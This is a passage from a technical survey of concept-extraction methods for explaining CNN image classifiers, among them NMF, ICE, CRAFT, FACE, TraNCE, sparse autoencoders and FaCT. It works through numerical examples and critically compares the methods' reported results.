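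With real activations, the two sides are only approximately equal. Non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) looks for the matrices that minimise

½‖A − UV‖², with no negative entries in U or V,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries. The restriction suits CNNs, because most of their layers replace negative activations with zero anyway. It also means that concepts can only add to one another. Principal component analysis (PCA), an older factorization, allows negative weights. It might describe a patch as five units of one concept minus three of another, which is hard to picture.

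Finding the best U and V exactly is impractical for large matrices. Algorithms therefore hold V fixed and solve for U, then hold U fixed and solve for V, and repeat. The error never rises, but different starting points can lead to different answers.

More than one factorization can be exact. Suppose ears and snow always appear together, and the two patches are (2, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 1). The concepts (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 0) rebuild both patches exactly, with weights (2, 1) and (1, 2). But the patches themselves can also be the concepts, and then each concept mixes ear and snow. NMF can therefore mix things that appear together in the training photographs, even when the error is zero.

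### ICE: factorizing whole feature maps

*Invertible Concept-based Explanations for CNN Models with Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors* (Zhang, Madumal and colleagues, 2020) proposed ICE as a replacement for ACE. ICE passes photographs of a class through the network without segmenting or cropping them, and treats each grid position of the feature map as a row of A. For ResNet-50, 1,000 photographs give 49,000 rows of 2,048 numbers.

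"Invertible" means that a user can turn the concept weights back into features and pass those through the rest of the network. Whatever the concepts miss goes into a residual R, so that A = UV + R. If only pooling and a linear layer follow, the class score splits into

S = ū V w + r̄ w + b,

where ū and r̄ are the averages of U and R over the grid positions, w holds the class weights and b is a constant. The product Vw gives each concept a fixed relevance to the class, and r̄w is the part of the score that the concepts leave unexplained.

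If the three patches in the table are the three positions of a tiny image and the class weights are (3, −1, 1), the ear concept has a relevance of 3 + 1 = 4 and the snow concept has a relevance of −1. Averaged over the three positions, the ear concept's weight is 4/3 and the snow concept's is 2, so ears contribute 4 × 4/3 = 5.33 and snow contributes −1 × 2 = −2, for a total of 3.33. Multiplying the average features (1.33, 2, 1.33) by the class weights and adding the results also gives 3.33. In earlier layers, relevance varies from image to image, so ICE can only estimate it from average gradients.

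Zhang and colleagues ran the method for all 1,000 ImageNet classes and for 200 bird species, with 5 to 50 concepts per class. They compared NMF with PCA and with k-means on the same grid positions. PCA preserved the network's predictions best, NMF came close, and k-means was worst. With 30 or more concepts, classifying from features rebuilt with NMF or PCA reduced accuracy by about 2–5%.

They also ran a study with 157 participants, using the matching task that Grobrügge and colleagues later adopted to test HU-MCD. The table shows how often participants chose the right concept from five options.

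| Network and images | NMF | K-means | PCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 74.4% | 66.3% | 37.8% |
| Inception-V3, ImageNet | 62.6% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| ResNet-50, birds | 81.1% | 78.6% | 57.0% |

NMF clearly beat PCA in all three settings, but its lead over k-means was statistically significant only for Inception-V3. PCA, which preserved the predictions best, was therefore the hardest for people to understand. NMF is a compromise, nearly as accurate as PCA and at least as understandable as k-means.

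### CRAFT: crops and recursion

CRAFT, which Fel and colleagues developed after ICE, returns to image patches. Its steps are:

1. Collect images that the network assigns to the class, including those it gets wrong. Fel and colleagues stress that using only correct predictions could hide biases.
2. Cut crops from these images and enlarge each to the network's input size. Many networks see crops during training, so this should disturb them less than ACE's grey padding.
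3. Average each crop's feature map over its positions, which gives one row of A per crop.
4. Apply NMF, with 25 concepts in the paper's experiments.
5. For a new image, keep V fixed and find the non-negative weights that best rebuild its features.

In ICE's formula, a vector from the top of the grid enters A in the same way as one from the bottom. The formula therefore doesn't support Fel and colleagues' criticism that ICE ties concepts to a location, treating grass at the top of an image and grass at the bottom as different concepts. Position could matter only indirectly, for instance if the image border changes nearby activations.

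CRAFT uses the recursion in its name to split concepts that are hard to interpret into sub-concepts. Late layers tend to merge everything that belongs to one class, since the final layer has to separate the classes with a linear rule. For an unclear concept, CRAFT takes the 10% of crops with the highest weights, computes their activations at an earlier layer and applies NMF again.

Fel and colleagues tested this by asking people to find the odd one out among five crops. Among 37 laypeople, accuracy rose from 61.1% for concepts to 67.0% for sub-concepts. Among 36 machine-learning experts, it rose from 70.2% to 74.8%, but this increase was not statistically significant. When asked whether a concept or a sub-concept better suited a given crop, both laypeople and experts chose the sub-concept about three times out of four.

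### Sobol indices: relevance from random changes

To measure relevance, CRAFT multiplies every concept weight of an image by its own random number M between 0 and 1, rebuilds the features and records the resulting class score Y. After many repetitions, it calculates each concept's total Sobol index, a measure from the field of sensitivity analysis:

Sᵢ = E[ Var(Y | all M except Mᵢ) ] / Var(Y).

This is the share of the variance in Y that would remain, on average, if all the other random numbers were fixed.

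Suppose the score is linear and two concepts contribute 4 and −2 to it, so that Y = 4M₁ − 2M₂. The random numbers M₁ and M₂ have the same variance, so the Sobol indices are 16/20 = 0.8 and 4/20 = 0.2. Because the coefficients are squared, a Sobol index measures how much a concept affects the score but not whether it raises or lowers it, whereas ICE's relevance keeps the sign.

In return, the index captures interactions. If the class required both concepts at once, so that Y = M₁M₂, each index would be 4/7. The two indices add up to more than 1 because each includes the joint effect.

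To compare Sobol indices with TCAV scores, Fel and colleagues used each to rank the concepts, then removed or added concepts in that order. On 100,000 ImageNet images, the network's output changed faster with the Sobol ranking, including when they replaced NMF with PCA or two other factorizations. The test somewhat favours Sobol indices because it sets concept weights to zero, and the indices are computed by shrinking those same weights. TCAV only measures whether a very small change in a concept raises or lowers the output.

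### Concept heatmaps and CRAFT's main result

A heatmap for a single concept requires knowing how the concept's weight changes when a pixel changes. Because the weight comes from an optimisation instead of a formula, CRAFT uses implicit differentiation. This starts from the conditions that hold at the optimum and calculates how the weights must change to keep satisfying them when the features change. In the toy example with V fixed, the ear weight is half the sum of the first and third channels, so raising either channel by 1 raises the weight by 0.5, and the second channel has no effect. Ordinary backpropagation then traces these effects to the pixels.

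CRAFT's main result comes from a test of whether explanations help people predict a network's answers on new images. Fel and colleagues divided participants' accuracy by that of people who had trained without explanations, so a score above 1 means the explanations helped. When the task was to distinguish huskies from wolves, where the network had a hidden bias, CRAFT scored 1.53, the best heatmap method 1.34 and ACE 1.15. For a network that classifies leaves, CRAFT narrowly beat the best heatmap method, 1.15 to 1.13. For red foxes and kit foxes, CRAFT scored 0.87, and no method exceeded 1.

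The researchers also ran CRAFT on a ResNet-50 with random weights. The concepts changed drastically and mostly reflected colour, so the usual concepts depend on what the network has learned and not just on the photographs. They acknowledge that NMF needs enough images of the class and does not guarantee a unique solution, though their results varied little between runs.

### MCD: concepts with more than one direction

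NMF represents each concept as a single direction, while MCD, from Vielhaben and colleagues, allows a concept to be a subspace. MCD first clusters the feature vectors, then uses each cluster's principal directions as the basis of a concept. These are the directions along which the cluster's members vary most.

Suppose fox fur produces the vectors (4, 1, 0), (1, 4, 0) and (3, 3, 0), depending on the light. NMF would need two concepts to represent them, perhaps "pale fur" and "dark fur". MCD can use a single concept, "fur", that covers the plane of the first two channels.

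MCD's main result is that a linear class score splits exactly into concept contributions and a remainder. For example, if the fur part of the vector (3, 3, 2) is (3, 3, 0), the remainder is (0, 0, 2). With class weights (1, −0.5, 0.5), fur contributes 1.5 and the remainder contributes 1, for a total score of 2.5.

The extra freedom makes a concept harder to summarise. With the same class weights, the fur vector (4, 1, 0) contributes 3.5 and (1, 4, 0) contributes −1, so the same concept can raise the class score in one photograph and lower it in another. This may partly explain why participants in the HU-MCD study had trouble telling MCD's concepts apart. An exact split also doesn't show how well the concepts alone predict the output. Kumar and Ahuja's SURF benchmark measures this for ICE, CRAFT and MCD.

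### Why a small reconstruction error can change the prediction

NMF keeps whatever accounts for most of the activation, whether or not the classifier depends on it. Suppose an image has features h = (10, 1), and the logit of the first of two classes exceeds that of the second by 5h₂ − 3. This difference is 2, so the first class has a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88.

A factorization that drops the second coordinate leaves (10, 0). It loses 1 of the 101 units of squared length, or about 1%. But the logit difference is now −3 and the probability falls to 0.05. The KL divergence between the two predictions is

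0.88 ln(0.88/0.05) + 0.12 ln(0.12/0.95) ≈ 2.33 nats,

using unrounded probabilities. (A nat is the unit of divergence when the logarithm is natural.)

*Naming the Concepts Classifiers Rely On* (Akash, Bhusal and colleagues, 2026) points out that if only pooling and a linear layer follow, a small error in the features limits how much the logits can change. Bhusal and colleagues' conference slides on FACE conclude that there is no bound on how far the predictions can move, which is too strong for any particular network. In the example, the error has length 1 and the weights (0, 5) have length 5, so the logit difference can change by at most 5, and it does change by 5. This limit is useless here because the difference was only 2 to begin with.

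Bhusal and colleagues found that after CRAFT's reconstruction of the activations, a ResNet-34 recognised only 40% of the train images it had originally classified correctly. For English springers, CRAFT and ICE kept the right label but changed the probabilities considerably.

Such failures look much rarer in a broader sample. Across 500 ImageNet classes, Akash and colleagues found that the predicted class stayed the same after reconstruction in 97.6% of cases with CRAFT and 99.7% with ICE. On 364 scene classes, the figures were 94.7% and 99.5%. Only a change of label lowers these percentages, so a case like the English springers would not show up in them.

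### FACE: adding the prediction to the objective

FACE (Faithful Automatic Concept Extraction), which Bhusal and colleagues presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, penalises changes in the prediction directly. It minimises

½‖A − UV‖² + λ KL( f(A) ‖ f(UV) ), with no negative entries in U or V.

Here f is the rest of the network including the softmax, and λ sets the weight of the second term. MACE uses a KL loss for the same purpose but trains an extractor network, while FACE adjusts only the entries of U and V.

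In the two-feature example, the reconstruction term is 0.5 for the copy (10, 0) and 2 for the copy (8, 1), so plain NMF selects (10, 0). FACE adds the KL term, which with λ = 1 raises the total for (10, 0) to 2.83. The total for (8, 1) stays at 2 because that copy leaves the prediction unchanged, so FACE selects (8, 1).

The usual NMF algorithms can't handle the KL term, so FACE uses projected gradient descent:

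1. Choose starting values for U and V from a singular value decomposition of A, a standard way to find its strongest directions.
2. Calculate how the objective changes with each entry, and move every entry a small step downhill.
3. Set any entry that has become negative to zero. This is the projection.
4. Repeat until the objective barely changes.

The method crops patches of 64 × 64 pixels from correctly classified photographs, uses 25 concepts, and measures relevance with Sobol indices, as in CRAFT. Processing one ImageNet class with 1,500 images took about 31 seconds on an older graphics card. At that rate, all 1,000 classes would take less than nine hours, so extracting separate concepts for every class is far more practical than with MACE or PACE.

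### What Pinsker's inequality guarantees

The theoretical argument for FACE rests on Pinsker's inequality, a general result about probability distributions. If p and q are the predictions before and after reconstruction, then

‖p − q‖₁ ≤ √(2 KL(p‖q)),

where the left side adds up the absolute differences over all classes. Half of that sum is the largest amount by which the probability of any class, or any group of classes, can differ. This amount is therefore at most √(KL/2).

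In the example, the bound is √(2.33/2) = 1.08, which rules nothing out because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. The actual difference is 0.83. The bound is informative only when the KL divergence is below 2 nats, and it is tight enough to be useful only when the divergence is much smaller. For example, a divergence of 0.02 nats limits the difference to 0.1.

The guarantee is also not specific to FACE, since the inequality holds for any pair of predictions. On ImageNet with a ResNet-34, the average KL divergence was 0.220 for FACE, 0.240 for CRAFT and 0.359 for ICE. The corresponding limits on the average change are 0.33, 0.35 and 0.42. Any advantage for FACE must come from achieving a smaller divergence, and its advantage over CRAFT is slight in this case.

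Bhusal and colleagues also argue that the KL term makes the network behave almost linearly with respect to the concepts. This doesn't follow, because matching the two predictions doesn't limit how the softmax responds when someone changes a concept's weight. Even if the predictions agree perfectly, the softmax is just as curved at that point as before.

### Results on ImageNet, COCO and CelebA

The experiments used 10 ImageNet classes, 5 classes from COCO (a dataset of everyday scenes) and 4 from CelebA (photographs of celebrities): black hair, blond hair, gray hair and wearing a hat. Two scores measure faithfulness. For insertion, the researchers set all concept weights to zero, restore them in order of relevance, and average the accuracy along the way. For deletion, they remove the most relevant concepts first and average the loss of accuracy. Higher scores are better for both. The table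 gives the results for ResNet-34.

| Images | Method | Squared error | KL divergence | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | ICE | 0.296 | 0.359 | 0.908 | 0.484 |
| | CRAFT | 0.451 | 0.240 | 0.932 | 0.752 |
| | FACE | 0.497 | 0.220 | 0.969 | 0.891 |
| COCO | ICE | 0.308 | 0.596 | 0.883 | 0.632 |
| | CRAFT | 0.457 | 0.600 | 0.861 | 0.691 |
| | FACE | 0.462 | 0.458 | 0.971 | 0.894 |
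| CelebA | ICE | 0.148 | 0.212 | 0.910 | 0.365 |
| | CRAFT | 0.498 | 0.110 | 0.953 | 0.604 |
| | FACE | 0.375 | 0.021 | 0.971 | 0.635 |

On all three datasets, FACE has the lowest divergence and the highest faithfulness scores, and ICE has the lowest squared error. The results are similar for MobileNetV2, a smaller CNN, though FACE's lead in divergence on ImageNet is much clearer there (0.221 against 0.400 for CRAFT).

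With 25 concepts, FACE's deletion score on ImageNet is 0.891, roughly the score it would get if accuracy stayed perfect after removing two concepts and then dropped to zero. CRAFT's score corresponds to about five removals and ICE's to about twelve. FACE therefore concentrates the prediction in very few concepts. This may be because the network itself relies on few concepts, but a factorization that blended ears, fur and snow into one dominant concept would also score well on both tests.

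The larger comparison by Akash and colleagues supports the ranking on deletion. Over 500 ImageNet classes, FACE scored 0.939, CRAFT 0.808 and ICE 0.545. Their own method, which fixes the concept names in advance and minimises only the reconstruction error, scored 0.902. But it beat FACE on insertion, 0.973 to 0.952, so a KL term is not necessary for high scores.

### Does the KL term cause the improvement?

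Bhusal and colleagues recommend λ = 10⁻⁵ for ImageNet. At that setting, a divergence of 0.3 adds only 0.000003 to the objective, so FACE would still choose (10, 0) in the two-feature example.

An appendix to the paper lists the average divergence on 10,000 ImageNet images for different values of λ. The lowest average is 0.302, both at λ = 10⁻²⁵, where the KL term has practically no influence, and at 10⁻⁵. The average rises to 0.420 at 0.1, 0.476 at 1 and 1.744 at 100,000.

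If the algorithm always found the best solution, a heavier penalty could not increase the divergence, so the optimisation must be failing to find it at high λ. Bhusal and colleagues suggest that matching probabilities across 1,000 classes is hard, but this doesn't explain why the term has no measurable effect at the recommended setting. The value of 0.302 is also higher than CRAFT's 0.240 and the 0.220 in the main results for what appears to be the same set-up.

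Other results in the paper are hard to reconcile with a KL term that has almost no weight. The paper reports that a small penalty clearly improved insertion and deletion. Replacing the KL term with a squared error on the logits raised the divergence from 0.220 to 0.315 and lowered the deletion score from 0.891 to 0.824. Reversing the order of the two predictions in the KL term, to match the order used in MACE, gave a divergence of 0.279 and a deletion score of 0.875.

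The starting values may matter more than the KL term. For the class "golf", random starting values gave a divergence of 1.49 and a deletion score of 0.39, while starting from the singular value decomposition gave 0.09 and 0.92 with the same objective. The ImageNet results therefore show that FACE's whole procedure works well, but they are weak evidence that the KL term helps.

CelebA provides better evidence because the recommended λ there is 100,000, which gives the term real weight. FACE's divergence on CelebA is a fifth of CRAFT's, though the probabilities are presumably easier to match with only four classes.

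The paper lists this need to tune λ for each dataset as a limitation, and the two recommended values differ by a factor of ten billion. FACE explains a class as a whole, not individual predictions, and it works only with CNNs. Bhusal and colleagues didn't test whether people can understand the concepts, and the extra term might have made them less clear. In the gray-hair class, for example, CRAFT's top concept shows hair and FACE's shows facial features. The network may use facial signs of age, but a picture of the concept can't confirm that.

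### TraNCE and the case for non-linear reconstruction

ICE, CRAFT and FACE rebuild features as weighted sums of concept vectors. Akpudo, Gao and colleagues (2025) argue in *TraNCE* that such sums are too simple for classes that differ in fine details, such as breeds of dog. TraNCE replaces the factorization with a variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE's encoder gives a mean and a spread for each number in its compressed code, and the decoder rebuilds the input from numbers drawn at random from the distributions these define. For ResNet-50, the encoder reduces 2,048 channels to 1,024, then 512, then 32 concepts, and the decoder reverses these steps.

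The argument is partly right, because non-linear methods can describe some data more compactly than linear ones. If the features always have the form (t, t²), as in (1, 1), (2, 4) and (3, 9), a non-linear decoder can rebuild them from the single number t, whereas a linear method needs two concepts. Akpudo and colleagues also claim to have proved that a valid decomposition should be non-linear, but they give no mathematical proof, so their case depends on their experiments.

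The table shows each method's fidelity, or how closely the class scores from the rebuilt features match the original ones. Each method used 32 concepts.

| Network | Class | ICE with NMF | ICE with PCA | CRAFT | TraNCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Australian kelpie | 95.2% | 97.4% | 97.6% | 97.9% |
| | Chihuahua | 94.3% | 96.6% | 98.2% | 98.4% |
| | Macaw | 95.2% | 98.0% | 98.8% | 98.3% |
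| | Eagle | 96.8% | 98.7% | 98.6% | 98.2% |
| Inception-V3 | Australian kelpie | 94.7% | 96.3% | 96.7% | 96.6% |
| | Chihuahua | 93.6% | 96.3% | 98.4% | 98.7% |
| | Macaw | 93.3% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| | Eagle | 98.0% | 98.7% | 98.7% | 99.2% |

TraNCE comes first in five of the eight rows, but never by more than half a percentage point. CRAFT and ICE both use NMF, yet the gap between them is larger than TraNCE's lead over CRAFT in every row. PCA is also linear and beats ICE's NMF in every row, so linearity can't be the main reason for NMF's lower fidelity in ICE. A slightly better fit from TraNCE's VAE is unsurprising because it has about 5 million weights, while 32 concept vectors of 2,048 channels have about 65,000 entries.

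Akpudo and colleagues also propose the Faith score, the average of fidelity and "coherence". The paper's formula for fidelity gives a relative error, for which lower is better, so the percentages in the table are presumably 100% minus that error. Coherence, a measure from signal processing, treats the original and rebuilt predictions as two signals and measures how consistently they are related at each frequency, on a scale from 0 to 1.

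Coherence is meant to measure whether concepts are consistent, but its formula compares only predictions, so it would not detect a concept that showed a beak in one photograph and a branch in the next. It also ignores scale. If every rebuilt score were half the original, coherence would be 100% and fidelity 50%, which gives a Faith score of 75%. Coherence was at least 98% for every concept method tested, so including it in the Faith score mostly shrinks the differences between methods. For the kelpie class and ResNet-50, TraNCE leads ICE with NMF by 2.7 points in fidelity but by only 1.5 in Faith.

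A more basic difficulty is measuring a concept's relevance to a class. In a ResNet-50, the class score is a weighted sum of the pooled features from the last feature map, so each unit of a linear concept changes the score by a fixed amount. With a non-linear decoder, the effect of one concept depends on the values of the others, and no single direction represents it. TraNCE nevertheless calculates contributions with a fixed matrix of concept vectors. Its three encoder layers can't be reduced to such a matrix if there are non-linear steps between them, and without those steps the encoder would be linear.

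Akpudo and colleagues note that the VAEs in TraNCE take more compute and are sensitive to their settings. Across nine classes and six networks, only 15 to 24 of the 32 concepts stood out clearly from the others, and the rest were duplicates or hard to interpret.

Non-linear extraction may help more in earlier layers, where the rest of the network is non-linear. Akpudo and colleagues tried earlier layers, but the Faith scores fell there. Sparse autoencoders are a compromise because they compute the concept weights with a non-linear encoder but rebuild the features as a weighted sum of fixed directions.

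## Concepts found for one class and concepts shared between classes

ICE, CRAFT and FACE find a separate set of concepts for each class, so applying them to all classes of a 1,000-class network produces 1,000 sets. The alternative is to fit one shared set to images of all classes.

### Short lists and repeated concepts

A class-specific set is easier to read. Its 25 or so concepts describe what fox photographs typically contain, such as ears, muzzles and snow, so someone interested only in foxes can ignore the other 999 classes. Kumar and Ahuja cite psychological studies showing that people can hold only a few items in working memory, which favours explanations with few concepts. Class-specific sets also have a technical advantage, according to Zhang and colleagues, because using images related to the concept reduces the error when ICE has to estimate relevance from average gradients.

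A small shared set can also miss patterns that only one class has. If a pattern occurs in one of 1,000 equally common classes, leaving it out adds very little to the total reconstruction error.

As with MACE and PACE, the main drawback is duplication. At 25 concepts per class, 1,000 classes need 25,000 vectors, and nothing links vectors that represent the same pattern. For example, in *FaCT*, Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025) applied CRAFT to a ResNet-50, using a basketball photograph that another network had mistaken for volleyball. CRAFT found a "floor" concept for each sport, but nothing in its output connected the two.

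A single set of concepts for all classes shows directly which classes share a concept. *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which introduced ConceptSHAP, found that rabbits, squirrels and weasels shared a concept for oval heads with large round eyes. Another concept, based on a bobcat's head, also covered lions, antelopes and gorillas. The paper describes these heads as more rectangular, but the network may be responding to something else they have in common.

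Fitting several classes together can also separate things that always occur together in one class. In the earlier NMF example, the patches (2, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 1) could serve as concepts, each mixing ear and snow. Suppose another class adds a patch with ears and no snow, (1, 0, 1). No non-negative mixture of the first two patches can produce it, because every mixture of them contains some snow. An exact factorization with two concepts must now include a pure ear concept.

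### Applying fox concepts to a horse

Class-specific methods take their images from the training set, but they create a distribution gap within it, between the images used to find a concept and the images of other classes it is later applied to. For example, these methods find fox concepts using only photographs of foxes, but explaining why the network did not label a horse as a fox requires applying those concepts to a photograph of a horse.

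Suppose a layer has three features, and the fox score adds the first two and subtracts the third. The third feature, which might respond to long faces, is almost zero in fox photographs, so the fox concepts cover only the first two.

| Photograph | Features | Network's fox score | Score from the fox concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fox | (4, 3, 0.1) | 6.9 | 7 |
| Horse | (0.1, 0.2, 3) | −2.7 | 0.3 |

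No fox concept can represent the third feature, so for the horse, the concepts keep 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.3 and lose the −3. This turns strong evidence against fox into weak evidence for it. In a test on fox photographs, the error would be only 0.1.

A test that checks only the predicted class could miss the problem even on images of horses. If horse is the only other class and its own concepts reproduce its score of 3 exactly, the probability of fox rises from 0.003 to 0.06, but horse remains the predicted class by a wide margin.

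Fox concepts can also seem to be present in a horse, because Fel and colleagues choose the non-negative weights that best reconstruct the new image's features. Suppose the fox concepts are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0.2), where the second represents a muzzle. The muzzle's weight on the horse is then 0.77 instead of 0.2, because a higher weight helps to match the large third feature. This raises the fox score computed from the concepts to 0.72, even further from the true score of −2.7.

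In the table's example, the remainder that ICE and MCD keep would contribute −3 and restore the correct total, but the user couldn't see from it what counted against fox. Kumar and Ahuja attribute part of the low faithfulness they measured across several methods to class-specific fitting. The gap matters little for explaining why fox photographs get high fox scores, but much more for explaining why the network confused two classes.

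### Learning one shared set with a sparse autoencoder

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) can learn thousands of shared concepts from the activations of all classes. For an activation vector a, it computes

z = ReLU(Wa + b) and â = Σₖ zₖdₖ,

where each dₖ is a concept vector, zₖ is its weight and â is the reconstruction. Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Discover-then-Name*, train such an autoencoder by minimising

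‖a − â‖² + λ Σₖ zₖ.

The second term penalises large weights, so most of them become zero. An SAE can therefore have more concepts than the layer has channels and still describe each activation with only a few concepts.

Suppose a layer has two channels, and the concept vectors are (1, 0) for "ear", (0, 1) for "snow" and (0.6, 0.8) for "fur". The activation (3, 4) could be 3 units of ear plus 4 of snow, or 5 units of fur. Both descriptions are exact, but the penalty on the sum of the weights is smaller for fur alone, because its weight is 5 and the other two add up to 7. The penalty also shrinks the weights, so with λ = 1 the best weight for fur is 4.5 instead of 5. TopK autoencoders avoid this shrinkage by dropping the penalty and keeping only the k largest weights.

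An SAE needs no concept labels, but its training images still affect what it learns. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained SAEs on activations from the CNN's own ImageNet training photographs. Rao and colleagues used a separate image collection, CC3M, to train an SAE that explains CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Using a separate collection to explain an ordinary classifier would bring back a distribution gap between the SAE's training images and the classifier's.

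*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) also raises serious doubts about whether SAEs find the right concepts. It tested four designs on artificial data with known features, and three recovered only 7–9% of the features while explaining about 71% of the variance. On real activations, versions with random concept directions or random activation patterns performed about as well as fully trained ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability and 0.73 against 0.72 for causal editing. Good reconstruction and sensible-looking examples are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the concepts a network uses.

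### SCE: shared concepts from incremental NMF

*SCE* (Shared Concept Extractor), which Kamakshi and Krishnan presented in January 2024, uses NMF to find shared concepts. Memory makes this difficult, because ImageNet's 1.28 million training photographs produce about 63 million activation vectors at the last feature map of a ResNet-50, and storing them takes roughly 514 gigabytes at four bytes per number.

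SCE therefore uses incremental NMF, which works through the data in batches. A typical version repeats these steps:

1. Load a batch of activations A and find its concept weights U, with the concept vectors V fixed.
2. Add UᵀU and UᵀA to two running totals.
3. Use the totals to improve V, then discard the batch.

This works because the NMF objective depends on V only through those two products. With 500 concepts, the totals contain about 1.3 million numbers, or 5 megabytes, regardless of the number of photographs.

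Unlike PACE, SCE extracts concepts before estimating their relevance to the prediction and how far each encodes colour, texture or shape. This order simplifies training, but NMF can then drop a faint pattern that distinguishes two classes. SCE found both genuine and spurious concepts that several ImageNet-trained networks use to group and distinguish related classes.

### What makes a concept discriminative

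When several classes share a concept, researchers have to decide which of those classes it helps to explain. PACE's stated aim was to find "discriminative" concepts, but a concept could be called discriminative because it appears often in a class, because it is absent from other classes, or because it changes the class score.

A concept's frequency within a class is the easiest property to measure. *Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) selects the concepts that activate most often in a class's training images. These concepts are typical of the class but may also be common in others. Grass, for example, could rank high for foxes, horses and sheep.

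Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for that by comparing a concept's frequency in the class with its frequency overall:

PMI = ln( P(concept | class) / P(concept) ).

If grass appears in 80% of fox photographs and 60% of all photographs, its PMI is 0.29. A white tail tip that appears in 30% of fox photographs and 0.3% of all photographs has a PMI of 4.6.

But a concept can be exclusive to one class and still have little effect on that class's score. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 8,192 features on the last feature map of ConvNeXt-Tiny, a CNN that recognised 70 aircraft families with 92.2% accuracy. For three of the eight features tested, the 50 most active patches all came from one family. The table compares the effect of removing each feature from the whole feature map with the effect of blurring the image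 around the feature's most active patch.

| Aircraft family | Fall in its logit after removing the feature | Fall after blurring the region |
|---|---|---|
| Boeing 737 | 0.073 | 4.303 |
| Dash 8 | 0.151 | 5.644 |
| Boeing 747 | 0.237 | 4.629 |

Removing a feature never changed the predicted family. The features identified regions that matter, but each was only a small part of what the network used there. Sharma suggests that the evidence is spread over many features and positions. The SAE may also have split one concept into several features, so removing one would understate the concept's effect. Blurring, by contrast, affects everything in up to 9 of the 49 positions.

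A feature can be active often for a class without having much effect on how accurately the network classifies it. In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) found a "tower" feature in a ResNet-18 that was often active for both churches and petrol pumps. Suppressing it lowered accuracy for petrol pumps but hardly changed it for churches, perhaps because the network could still recognise churches by features such as steeples and stained glass. The suppression weakens the classifier's weights on every channel the feature uses, so it can also weaken other features.

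Suppressing the tower feature also slightly raised accuracy for chain saws. Flovik concludes that the network treats towers as evidence against chain saws. Alternatively, a lower petrol pump score may have stopped the network from mistaking some chain saws for petrol pumps.

In *Concept Based Explanations and Class Contrasting*, Herdt and Otero Baguer (2025) address the narrower question of why a network prefers one class to another. For example, a fur concept that adds 4 to both the fox and wolf scores does not affect the choice between them.

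If we want to explain what a network computes, we should call a concept "discriminative" only when it changes the class score or the difference between two class scores. A concept's frequency and exclusivity are useful descriptions of the images, but we can calculate them without the classifier's output.

In *ClasSAE*, Stępień, Mazur and colleagues (2026) train an SAE to learn features and assign them to classes at the same time, so that some features belong to one class and others are shared by many. They tested the method on CLIP, not on a CNN classifier. The main version explained 93.4% of the variance in the activations, compared with 97.3% for a similar SAE trained without class labels. Using only the features and their class assignments, the method correctly classified 75% of ImageNet's validation images.

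Stępień and colleagues show that, in a simplified setting, the best assignment gives a feature to a class when its PMI with that class exceeds a cut-off. The cut-off contains the term −ln P(concept), which cancels the same term in the PMI, so the rule again selects features by frequency, keeping those active in a large enough share of the class's images. Their experiments used a different loss that also penalises matches with wrong classes. Neither loss measures a concept's effect on a classifier's score.

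### FaCT: putting shared concepts inside the network

FaCT, which Parchami-Araghi and colleagues presented at NeurIPS in 2025, makes shared concepts part of the calculation. It starts with an already trained B-cos network, a special design that removes the constant terms from its layers. Each unit has a weight vector w of length 1 and computes

(w · x) |cos(w, x)|^(B−1),

where x is its input and B is a fixed number greater than 1. The cosine reduces the output when the input and the weights point in different directions. With B = 2, w = (1, 0) and x = (3, 4), the dot product is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.8.

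Ordinary multiplication by the weights (0.6, 0) gives the same 1.8. These effective weights depend on the input, but for any one image the network can be written as a chain of matrix multiplications. FaCT uses this property as follows:

1. At a chosen layer, a TopK autoencoder with 8,192 or 16,384 concepts replaces the features with a reconstruction. Its encoder has no constant terms either.
2. The remaining layers receive only the reconstruction, so every logit depends entirely on the concepts.
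3. Multiplying the effective weights of those layers gives each concept a contribution, and the contributions add up exactly to the logit.
4. Multiplying the effective weights of the earlier layers traces each concept back to the pixels. The pixel contributions add up to the concept's activation.

If "ear" has an activation of 2 and an effective weight of 1.5 for fox, and "snow" has an activation of 3 and a weight of −0.5, they contribute 3 and −1.5 to the fox logit, which is 1.5. In one real example, a "yellow" concept from an early layer contributed 4.3% of the logit for "school bus".

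Even when the concepts' contributions sum exactly to the output, removing a concept can change the output by an amount different from its contribution. In the small B-cos example, the second input contributes nothing to the output of 1.8, but removing it changes the input to (3, 0) and the cosine to 1, which raises the output to 3.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested the contributions by deleting concepts in order of importance. The logit fell faster than when they ranked the concepts by gradients or Sobol indices. The comparison may be slightly unfair to Sobol indices, because the large number of concepts limited them to 4 sampling designs, whereas CRAFT uses 32.

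**FaCT needs a B-cos network, so it cannot explain an arbitrary trained CNN.** Someone with an ordinary ResNet-50 would have to replace it with a different model. FaCT's autoencoder also changes the B-cos network's calculation. On ImageNet, adding the autoencoder reduced accuracy by less than 3% compared with the original B-cos networks and added less than 0.2 milliseconds per image.

FaCT's shared set still contains class-specific concepts. A "fox head" concept was active for only two classes, while "animal eyes" covered many species. For a basketball photograph that the network labelled volleyball, concepts such as the ball, jerseys and limbs contributed to both logits, and others to only one. This explains the mistake more clearly than CRAFT's two unconnected floor concepts, although this is one example and the two methods explained different networks.

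### Measuring consistency with the C²-Score

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also propose the C²-Score, which measures whether a concept picks out similar things in different images. It uses DINOv2, a separate image model whose features tend to be similar for matching parts of different objects. The score works as follows:

1. For each image I, average the DINOv2 features over the pixels, weighting each pixel by its contribution to the concept. This gives a vector E(I).
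2. Compare the vectors from every pair of different images by cosine similarity, giving more weight to images where the concept is more active.
3. Subtract the result for a "random" concept, which highlights random pixels.

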